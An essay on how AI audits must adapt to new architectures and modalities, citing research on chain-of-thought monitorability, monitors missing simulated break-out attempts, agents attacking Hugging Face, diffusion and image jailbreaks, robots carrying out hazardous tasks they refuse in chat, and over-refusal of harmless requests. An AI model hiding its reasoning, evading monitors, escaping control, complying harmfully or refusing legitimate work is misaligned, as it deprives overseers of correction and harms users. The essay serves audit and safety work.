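The expression in brackets measures how much token j contributes to the output at token t, much as an attention weight does. Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf derived maps of these values in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024). Each channel in each layer has its own map, so the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 327,680, compared with 1,024 attention maps in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. The values can be negative and need not add up to one, so the auditor has to decide how to combine them, and that choice can change what the combined map shows.

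Another substitute is to change an earlier word, or copy part of the state from one run into another, and see whether the answer changes. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau used this approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) and found that Mamba recalls facts in much the same places as a transformer. Such interventions take longer than reading a map, but they provide better evidence of cause.

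An auditor can also try to reconstruct the text from the model's state to see what the model has lost. Tamanna Hossain and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) and found greater losses for mathematical tokens, organisation names and dialects other than Standard American English. The greater losses for these dialects could matter to an auditor checking for discrimination.

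Loss of information also calls for an extra behavioural test. If a system prompt forbids medical advice, the auditor should check whether the model still follows the rule after long and varied conversations. A transformer can fail this test too, but a model with a fixed-size state has another reason to fail. Alexandre Le Mercier, Chris Develder and Thomas Demeester (2026) gave several architectures the same memory test after inserting short phrases designed to overwrite the state. Jamba, with 52 billion parameters, failed badly, while pure transformers did not. A standard set of attacks written for transformers would probably not include such phrases.

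Jamba is a hybrid, with one attention layer in every eight. Hybrids can mislead an auditor who knows only transformers, because the familiar tools run without errors and produce real attention maps. Those maps don't show the information that passes through the other seven layers.

The skill required is tracing information through a recurrent state, together with enough mathematics to know what the substitute maps measure.

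### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model generates text over several rounds of refinement rather than from left to right. In the most common type, generation starts with a row of blank positions after the prompt. The model predicts a token for every blank at once, the software keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the rest, and the model predicts again with more of the text visible. This repeats for a set number of rounds, until no blanks remain. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) introduced LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters that works this way. Google showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in the same year.

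Such a model has no fixed next token, so it has no exact next-token probabilities. It gives probabilities for each blank, but these depend on which other positions are already filled. A three-token answer can be filled in six orders, and a ten-token answer in 3,628,800. Every order would give the same total probability if the model's predictions were perfectly consistent, but a trained network's predictions aren't, and filling several blanks at once adds further differences.

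Instead, the auditor can estimate a limit. The procedure is to pick a random fraction t between 0 and 1, blank out each token with probability t, and record how badly the model predicts the missing tokens. Averaging over many repetitions gives an upper bound on how improbable the model finds the text:

−log p(x) ≤ E[ (1/t) · Σ over blanks of −log p(xᵢ | visible text) ]

Nie and colleagues found that scoring an answer to a given prompt took more than 1,000 random samples to give stable results with this form, and 128 with a modified form. A transformer gives the exact score in one pass.

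This affects several routine tests:

- Checks for memorised training data and leaked exam questions often rely on exact probabilities. The auditor has to replace them with repeated estimates that include a margin of error, or ask the model to reproduce the text.
- Many multiple-choice benchmarks compare the probability of each answer. On a diffusion model, the auditor can estimate those probabilities or have the model write out its choice. The two methods may give different scores, so comparisons with a transformer's published score need care.
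- Testers sometimes fix the opening words of a reply to see whether the model continues a harmful answer. A diffusion model can accept fixed words at any position, which makes a test of the opening alone incomplete.
- Safety filters that read a reply as it appears assume that it appears in order. The auditor has to check what the filter does with text that arrives out of order.

The number of rounds is another setting to test. With fewer rounds, the model runs faster but fills more blanks at once, so findings from an audit with many rounds may not apply to a product that uses fewer.

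Diffusion models provide some of the best evidence that a safety test can fail to transfer between architectures. *The Devil behind the Mask* (Wen et al., 2025) compared established jailbreak attacks with one designed for the way diffusion models generate text. On one benchmark, the new attack succeeded up to 78.5 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method. An auditor who used only the earlier attacks would have reported that the model was much safer than it was. But once an attack is published, other auditors can add it to their tests, so specialist knowledge may help most when a design is new.

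Interpretability tools can behave differently across architectures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into features a person can often interpret. Inserting one into a transformer normally makes the model's predictions slightly worse, but *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds that inserting one into the early layers of a diffusion model can improve them. An auditor who judges the tool's quality by the change in prediction error, as is common with transformers, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

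### Models that reason in their activations

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors read it for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't show. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought can also be almost the only evidence in an investigation. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

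*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, warned that a model's chain of thought might be a fragile source of evidence. Every language model works out some intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down, but some architectures allow more of this than others.

A looped transformer sends each token through the same stack of layers several times before it produces output. The results of one pass become the input of the next. A stack of L layers that runs T times computes to the same depth as L × T separate layers, but has only the parameters of L layers. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192.

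Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less informative. They gave models questions together with a user's guess at the answer, which was correct, or with some other condition that should affect the answer. Another AI model then read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged using this information. For each question, the score was

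score = min( F / R, 1 ), where R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

P₁ is the share of answers that are correct with the added information, P₀ is the share that are correct without it, and F is the share of correct answers with the information in which the judge found it acknowledged. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the user's guess and 40% without it. At least half of its correct answers with the guess then depend on it. If the model acknowledges the guess in its reasoning for only 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

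The clearest changes came when the researchers told the models not to reveal what had influenced them. When they doubled the loops in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model from four to eight, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter reasoning nor lower accuracy explained the pattern. Ouro runs four loops by default, so the result may not hold for a model designed to run eight.

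The researchers also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models similar in size or depth. Under the same instruction, it averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Differences in training make this comparison less reliable, but it provides no evidence that looped models as a class are harder to monitor. An auditor who learns that a model is looped should still measure how well it can be monitored, at the number of loops that the product uses.

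Architecture is only one influence on how well an auditor can monitor a model through its written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, but so did better text prediction in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The paper describes both measures as imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

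The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reaches a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that auditors and monitors rely on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often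 this happens in ordinary use.

Auditors need to test whether reading a model's reasoning reveals problems, rather than rely on it to find them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a possible structure for these tests, a chain of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, each with its own indicator. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest broken condition in the chain is where monitoring first failed.

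The auditor also needs to know whether the reasoning shown is the model's original text, because a summary may omit the sentence that matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered more than one display mode and left the reasoning out by default for some models.

If the written reasoning proves uninformative, an auditor can still examine the model's behaviour and its activations. Probing activations takes more care on a looped model. Layer 10 of Ouro-2.6B produces four sets of activations for each token, one per pass, and a detector trained on the first may not work on the last. The auditor needs to know how to design tests, such as the one with the user's guess, and how to read activations.

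### How much carries over between architectures

A tester who sends prompts and studies replies doesn't need to know how the model produces them. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang used the same questions and the same judge for looped, dense and mixture-of-experts models. Scores varied at least as much between tasks as between models. Under the instruction not to reveal influences, all seven models scored above 94% on legal judgement, but none exceeded 64% on safety questions. A tester who understood the tasks could have learned a good deal from these scores without knowing any of the models' architectures.

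The diffusion and Jamba attacks show that behavioural tests have limits, and monitoring an agent's actions may also be getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that, in a weakly protected simulation, an AISI monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of break-out attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Greater capability could explain such a result without any change in architecture.

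Some methods that work on a model's internals also transfer. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested whether tools built for transformers work on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. They tried steering the models by adding a vector to their activations, reading the likely next token from intermediate layers, and recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of these methods worked, and the models' compressed state made it possible to improve some of them. *Towards Universality* (2024) later compared the features inside Mamba and transformer models and found that most were similar.

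Transferring an explanation method to a new architecture can take specialist work, though. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) adapts a method that traces a prediction back to the input words. The original method gave unfaithful explanations when applied to Mamba, and the researchers had to find and rework the components responsible. An auditor using the original version would have received a neat but wrong explanation and no error message.

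The second premise, that competence is partly specific to architecture, therefore holds mainly for examining a model's internals and for attacks that depend on how it generates text. It is unknown how long a good auditor of transformers would need to learn another architecture. An experienced engineer might learn to log a router in a few days, but learning to trace information through a recurrent state probably takes much longer. If most of these gaps in knowledge are small, a short course would be better than a separate certificate.

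In practice, an auditor may not know which expertise to bring. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023. The public learned from a press report in September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, that the model used looping for part of its design. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) reports that Pachocki said only that the depth of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models was at most about twice GPT-4's.

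Regulators may learn more about a model than outside auditors do. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), reports on monitorability go to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice. The developer would have to disclose the model's basic design to other auditors in confidence before those auditors choose a team. Otherwise, nobody could use architecture-specific certificates to match an auditor to a model.

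| Design | Audit step that changes | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | None; this is the baseline for probabilities, attention maps and probes | Statistics, elicitation and standard interpretability methods |
| Mixture of experts | Checking how much of the model the tests exercised | Logging router choices, measuring coverage and finding text that activates neglected experts |
| State-space or hybrid recurrent model | Tracing an answer to its source; testing what the model retains over long texts | Analysing and intervening on a recurrent state; knowing what attention maps leave out in a hybrid |
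| Diffusion language model | Tests based on exact token probabilities, fixed openings or left-to-right output | Estimating likelihoods by sampling; designing attacks and filter tests for text generated in any order |
| Model that reasons in its activations | Using written reasoning as evidence | Testing whether the reasoning is informative; probing activations, separately for each pass in a looped model |

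## How a model's inputs and outputs change what an auditor must know

A transformer can process text, images, sound and protein sequences with much the same architecture. An auditor who has mastered that architecture may still be unable to judge slurred speech, a robot arm's path or an amino acid sequence. Researchers have tested the second premise more directly for modality than for architecture, because they can give the same model the same request as text, speech or an image and compare the results.

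### Tokens and continuous signals

A text model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, often of around 100,000 entries. A tester can replace one token with another, such as "cat" with "car" or "dog", but can't change a token by 1%. To find out whether small changes disrupt a text model, the tester swaps words, adds typos or rephrases, then checks that the new text still means the same.

A picture consists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 of them. The tester sets a limit ε and allows any altered image x′ that satisfies

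max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

If ε is 8/255, each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which people often don't notice. That still allows up to 17^150,528 different images, so an auditor who tries some at random learns little about what a deliberate search would find. Someone with access to the weights can calculate which way to move each colour value to push the model towards an error. The same calculation is less useful for text, because a small step away from one token rarely lands on another.

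Safety training may also cover pictures less well. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers build safety mainly around text, which leaves models less protected against altered pictures.

A robustness result for images should state the limit on changes to the image (ε), the search method and the prompts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) examines harmless pictures that a safety filter wrongly labels unsafe after small changes. With ε set to 8/255 on one set of pictures, one method succeeded 95.2% of the time with the prompts used to design the changes, but 64.3% of the time with new, realistic prompts, so an auditor who reported only the first figure would overstate the weakness.

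An auditor needs to understand the signal to choose a limit on how much a test may alter it. The same change to a recording may be inaudible under music but obvious in a quiet room. Ordinary distortion from sources such as a poor phone line or heavy photo compression also matters.

Some modalities do not fit neatly into one category. Protein sequences are discrete, like text, but replacing one amino acid may have no effect or may stop the protein from working. Some robot models produce tokens that stand for movements, while others produce continuous movements (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Look Before You Jump In*).

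### Text

A text test in one language can miss failures in another. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two people who differed only in a demographic label, so the fair answer was to stay neutral. On written questions about criminality, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni stayed neutral in 26.8% of cases in English and 5.7% in Chinese.

Translating an English test set only partly solves the problem of testing a model in another language, because a translator may soften an insult or lose the ambiguity that made a question difficult. A linguist who knows the language can write cases the way its speakers would phrase them, including dialect and slang. Taking a word too literally can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process and gets a refusal.

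Text is the easiest output to judge in bulk. An answer key is enough for factual questions, and a second language model can usually recognise a refusal. The team still needs a domain expert in fields such as chemistry or medicine, where a fluent answer might be wrong.

### Images

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. They started from questions that at least one model had failed and kept those that at least three of four people solved. They added variants to make 136 groups of four, or 544 questions, of which 316 include an image. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools.

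An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second AI judge attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). However, both judges were among the tested models, and the researchers only spot-checked the labels. The 73% is also less disproportionate than it seems, because 58% of the questions had images.

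The difference between text and image questions is clearer evidence. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, answering each of the four questions in a group four times. The estimates for the nine best models ranged from 83% to 97% for text groups and from 64% to 89% for image groups.

Three of the findings affect how an auditor should work:

- One try per question hides unreliability. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.
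- Methods that bring out ability in text may do little for vision. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical questions and 3.1 on visual ones.
- People are poor guides to what a model will find hard. They did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

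An auditor who chooses pictures because they look difficult may test the wrong things. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short visual questions in seven categories, from reading text to tracking objects. It excludes ambiguous questions and uses only pictures that were checked to contain the evidence for the answer. Without those steps, a model might answer wrongly only because it misinterpreted the question.

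Images can also weaken refusals. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) presents harmful instructions from 100 test samples to three open models, once as text and once inside an image, with a safety reminder both times. Using images raised the attack success rates of the three models from 0% to 51.5%, from 25.3% to 39.2% and from 2.0% to 21.0%. The effect may be smaller elsewhere. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found an average rise of 7 percentage points when they turned harmful requests into images.

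*UniSAFE* (2026) tests image generators and separates the model's own refusals from requests that the surrounding system blocks. The commercial models showed signs of working safety filters, but the open models did not.

An image-forensics expert knows the traces that cameras, editing software and generators leave in a picture, and can judge whether a forged identity document would pass a bank's checks or whether a watermark survives cropping and compression. A chatbot tester's opinion on whether the picture looks real is a poor substitute for this expertise.

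### Speech and other audio

A transcript leaves out who is speaking, how they sound and who else is in the room. To measure how this affects safety, Wang, Liu and colleagues assembled 26,372 items in English and Chinese and tested eight model variants on them. In some tasks, the words themselves were harmful or sensitive, and the models received them as both text and speech. In others, the words were harmless, and only the voice or background sound made an ordinary reply inappropriate.

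Refusals carried over from text to speech quite well, but protection of secrets did not. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clear speech. On 800 items containing details such as account numbers, it disclosed the secret 23.9% of the time in text, 77.7% in clear speech and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background noise. A tester who checked only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the move to speech was safe.

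The models did even worse when the risk could only be heard. In 400 items, a child asked for help with something suitable only for an adult, such as using a power drill. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time and Gemini 3 Pro 59.5% of the time. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" under the transcript and took the safest reply from three text models, only 7.5% of those replies were direct answers. The leading speech models could usually identify the child when asked, but didn't act on it when responding to the request.

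Most of the speech in this benchmark is synthetic, because a speech generator can change one feature of a voice and keep the rest the same. In four comparisons with human recordings of the same scripts, average scores differed by about three percentage points.

Accents were harder to handle. The researchers discarded any clip in which speech-recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese varieties. An auditor checking how well a product serves people with different accents would want to keep some of those clips. A phonetician, who studies how people produce and hear speech sounds, would notice the problem and could also tell whether a synthetic accent resembles a real one.

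AI judges can score the words of a reply. On 480 responses, three AI judges and three people reached substantial agreement (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But if the model speaks, someone has to listen, because a transcript won't show a threatening tone or an imitation of a real person's voice. For music, alarms or machinery, the listener may need to be an audio engineer rather than a phonetician.

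### Video

Video adds order and timing. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) includes a clip in which a person shows objects to the camera seven times, but the model counted four. In other clips, an object is hidden and the containers are then shuffled, so describing any single frame accurately is not enough to track the object.

An auditor of a model that takes video has to know which frames reach the model. If the software that supplies them passes on one frame per second, an event that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame. A test might then reveal a limit of the software rather than of the model. A video engineer should check which frames are passed on and repeat important events at different points in a clip.

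Generated video takes a lot of expert time to judge. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao et al., 2026) tested four generators that produce video with sound. Three AI judges were unanimous on only 62% of the outputs, and the researchers noticed that the judges missed harm that arose from the combination of sound and picture. Three trained safety experts therefore rated all 32,592 outputs independently, and were unanimous on 96%. At 15 seconds each, those 97,776 ratings would take about 407 hours.

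### Robot actions

A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may carry it out with a robot arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five hazardous tasks, such as putting a pressurised can on a burner. The models refused 73% of 350 text requests. When they controlled the gripper of a simulated robot, they refused in 19% of 175 trials. Six of them also controlled a real robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

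Failure to recognise the objects explains only part of this, because telling the models what the objects were hardly changed the refusal rate in simulation. The sample has only five tasks, with one wording for each.

Chang and colleagues covered more situations, with 91 hazardous and 12 safe household scenes, all simulated. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked whether following the instruction would be risky, ten of twelve general-purpose models answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. But when the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger (50% of episodes, compared with 25% when the words alone made it clear).

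Test builders can draw on records of real accidents. Chang and colleagues used housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys, while *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) uses injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The simulator can act as the judge by checking after every step whether a dangerous arrangement has occurred. People agreed with Chang and colleagues' simulator on 98 of 100 sampled episodes. But it doesn't model heat or breakage, so it can detect that a tissue box is on a lit burner but can't determine whether the box catches fire.

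Auditors need a roboticist partly to distinguish a cautious model from an incompetent one. Chang and colleagues also tested eight models built specifically to control robots. These almost never refused, and they caused little harm mainly because they could rarely complete the tasks. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of episodes, and in 34.6% after extra training on harmless tasks made it more capable. A regulator who saw only the first figure might think the model was cautious.

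Training a robot to refuse hazardous tasks can reduce how often it completes them. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real robot arm completed hazardous tasks in 39.6% of attempts on average after training on safe tasks only, and in 0.4% when its training also included refusals. Its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same.

The roboticist also has to check the safeguards around the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about whether an action is dangerous down to collision avoidance. Testing only the model's language will not show whether a robot's arm stops when a hand gets in its way.

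### Biological sequences

An auditor cannot tell what a new protein does by reading its amino-acid sequence. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) points out that current safety tests for language models mostly evaluate natural language, whereas evaluating a protein sequence requires software that predicts the protein's structure and toxicity. A text-based test could therefore miss a dangerous protein because its sequence looks harmless.

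Comparing a protein's sequence with known hazards is not enough either. *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that AI design tools can produce proteins that act like known ones without closely resembling them, and argues for screening by function. Predictions of function can be wrong, so some evaluations also include laboratory tests. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) supplemented computer tests with laboratory checks of whether selected designs yielded the intended biological products.

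Expert help starts well before grading. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein-design software. Specialists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed its tasks, scoring guides and instructions for the human comparison group. The published version leaves out the pathogen, the properties under test and the scoring method, because those details could help someone cause harm.

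Test builders can also use harmless substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 laboratory study that used safe biological proxies to examine the risks of protein design. Choosing a substitute that is both safe and informative requires a biologist.

The right specialist depends on the audit question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised misuse, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. An audit with a laboratory stage needs expertise in both.

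### Harmless parts and harmful combinations

Suppose a user shows a model a photo of a packet of strong painkillers and asks aloud, "How many of these can I take?" The photo and the question are both harmless, but if the voice belongs to a small child, the model should tell the child to fetch an adult. Testing the photo, the words and the voice separately would not show whether the model does this.

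A model that accepts n modalities can receive 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is 11 for text, images, audio and video. Jiang and colleagues covered all 11 with 11,024 harmful requests, including 1,450 in which every part was harmless by itself. Three experts checked the parts separately and then the complete request, which is the only way to know that the harm comes from the combination.

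Harmless material can also hide a harmful part. A safety filter called GuardReasoner-Omni detected 88% of openly harmful requests when all four parts were harmful, but only 56% when one part was. In a separate comparison, adding harmless parts to the same harmful part reduced the filter's detection rate from 73% to 56%.

Even a request that is harmful in every form can get a different answer when the forms are combined. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, converted 972 harmful requests into 24 versions each, or 23,328 test cases, and gave them to 11 models. They counted only cases in which the model had understood the input:

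failure rate = harmful answers to understood requests / understood requests

Otherwise, a model that couldn't make out a noisy recording would look safe. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

| Model | One kind of input | Text with a picture, video or audio | Text, audio and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
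| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |

VITA-1.5 had the lowest rate of the five models on single inputs and one of the highest on combined inputs. An auditor who tested text, pictures and audio separately could not have predicted the second result.

Combining inputs can also make a request safer. *AOR-Bench* includes speech that sounds harmful on its own, but the background noise shows that the situation is legitimate. Refusing such a request is also a failure, so the tests need both harmful and harmless combinations.

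### What the law stops auditors from testing

Auditors can't test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material by prompting for it, as they would in other tests, because they might commit a crime if the model complied. In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. US federal law covers computer-generated images that people could not distinguish from those of a real child, and has no general exception for safety testing.

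In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. Without such permission, an auditor has to rely on indirect evidence. Authorised organisations can compare training data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the auditor can review the developer's filters and its procedures for reporting illegal material. The audit report should then say that nobody tested whether the model can generate such images.

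Some laws restrict the test material. A recording of someone's voice is personal data if it identifies them, and laboratory work with dangerous organisms may need a licence. The auditor should take legal advice in every country where the team works before the team writes any prompts.

Lawful material can still distress the people who rate it. Jiang and colleagues let annotators opt out of examples and plan to restrict access to their data.

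### Whether one general evaluator is enough

Many current models convert images and sound into lists of numbers that pass through the same layers as text. If those layers process all data the same way, one general evaluator could test any modality and call in specialists only to grade unfamiliar answers. Separate certificates for speech or video would then serve little purpose.

Some evidence suggests that safety training on some modalities partly carries over to others. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter trained on some modalities that could also recognise harmful content in others. Pan and colleagues found that safety training on text alone reduced MiniCPM-o 2.6's failure rate from 62% to 40% on requests that combined an image with text. Training that included images reduced it to 14%.

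Lee and colleagues tested the idea of a common form more directly. They gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training, either as text or as a picture of the same text, and recorded how often the model followed the passage. They summarised the difference as

G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.86 on one dataset, meaning it followed the passage 2.5 times as often when the passage was shown as a picture. The LLaVA models in the study followed text more often. An evaluator who knew only how a model behaved with text couldn't have predicted even which format it would follow more often.

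The speech and robot experiments also weaken the objection, because they show that a common internal form doesn't guarantee common behaviour. The models could often identify the child's voice or the danger in the kitchen when asked, but they failed to use this information when given another task.

It also doesn't tell the evaluator what to test. A generalist might never think to compare an adult's voice with a child's, or to check which accents a filter removes. The general evaluator can lead the audit and handle the sampling and statistics, but the specialists have to help design the tests as well as grade the answers. None of these studies compared audit teams with and without specialists, so we don't know how much they would improve the result.

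### Staffing an audit of text, voice and video

Suppose a developer wants an audit of a model that accepts text, voice and video and replies in text. The model can receive three single kinds of input and four combinations, so there are seven cases to cover. The team plans 300 harmful requests for each, enough to put the failure rate below about 1% if the model passes them all. That makes 2,100 test items. Since single tries can mislead, the team runs each item three times and collects 6,300 replies. (The repeats measure consistency and don't count as extra independent tests.)

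AI judges read all the replies first. Pan and colleagues used five AI judges and sent every three-to-two split to people, which happened in 8% to 12% of cases. At 12%, people would read 756 of the 6,300 replies. The team also gives them a random tenth of the other 5,544, in case the judges all make the same mistake, which brings the total to about 1,310. With three raters per reply and two minutes per rating, this takes 131 hours.

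The matched requests cover only harm that a writer can put into words. The phonetician therefore adds 100 harmless scripts, each recorded in an adult's and a child's voice, and the video specialist adds 100 clips in which the order of events changes the right answer. A six-week audit in two languages might need the following people:

| Role | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Lead evaluator | 6 weeks | Threat model, sampling, statistics and conclusion |
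| Audio and video engineer | 6 weeks | Delivering files as the real product would, checking which frames reach the model, robustness tests |
| Phonetician | 2 weeks | Choosing voices and accents, checking synthetic speech |
| Two linguists | 1 week each | Writing and checking cases in each language |
| Video-perception specialist | 2 weeks | Tests of counting, movement and order |
| Domain experts, such as a child-safety specialist | A few days each | Deciding what a safe answer is, grading disputed replies |
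| Lawyer | A few days | Deciding which tests are lawful and how to store recordings |
| Three raters | Just over 1 week each | Reading the sampled and disputed replies |

One person could fill two of these roles, and a lead evaluator with chatbot experience could run the text-only part with little help. The lead should bring in the phonetician and the video specialist in the first week, because a badly chosen set of voices or clips can't be fixed during grading.

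If the developer later let the model reply with video, the rating work would grow most. If the AI judges agreed unanimously on only 62% of outputs, as in Jiang and colleagues' study, people would have to watch about 2,400 of the 6,300 clips, plus any random sample. The team would also need an image-forensics expert.

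## How a notifying authority approves an assessment body

Suppose a laboratory wants to certify software that searches recorded phone calls for the voices of known fraudsters. The software would probably count as remote biometric identification, one of the few uses for which the AI Act generally requires an outside assessment. The laboratory has twelve staff, including two speech engineers and a lawyer, and has tested call-centre software for years. Before the laboratory can issue a certificate, its national notifying authority must find it competent, and the Commission and the other member states can object. The third premise, that authorities can verify competence technology by technology, depends on what these reviewers examine.

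### The application

The laboratory applies in the country where it is established. Under the European Commission's *Article 29*, it must describe the assessments it would carry out, the procedures (called modules) it would follow, and the types of AI system for which it "claims to be competent". It could claim competence for voice identification alone or for all biometric systems. The wider claim would attract more customers, but the laboratory would have to show that it can also assess systems that recognise faces or fingerprints.

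The authority checks the claim against the European Commission's *Article 31*, which covers competence in two paragraphs. Paragraph 10 requires "the requisite competence in the specific field", whether the body's own staff or outsiders do the work. Paragraph 11 requires the body to always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available. These staff need experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

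The laboratory would probably submit the engineers' CVs, training records, written test procedures and reports from earlier jobs. Article 31 does not specify a degree, an exam, years of experience or a number of specialists for each technology, so the authority must decide whether two speech engineers are "sufficient". Authorities in two countries could decide differently. The Act requires them to develop their procedures together, and the European Commission has set up a standing group where they can discuss problems with notified bodies.

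Article 31 also bars the laboratory's assessment staff from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. An engineer who builds voice-identification software may be the best person to find its flaws, but would have to stop building it before joining the assessment staff.

### Accreditation or documents

The laboratory can prove its competence with an accreditation certificate or other documents. European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, calls accreditation the preferred means for public authorities.

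To accredit the laboratory, the national accreditation body sends assessors, who read its procedures and case files, interview staff and watch them carry out an assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the assessors will find few real assessments under the AI Act to watch, and the laboratory may have to arrange a trial assessment with a willing developer. The accreditation body itself follows ISO/IEC 17011, which limits an accreditation cycle to five years.

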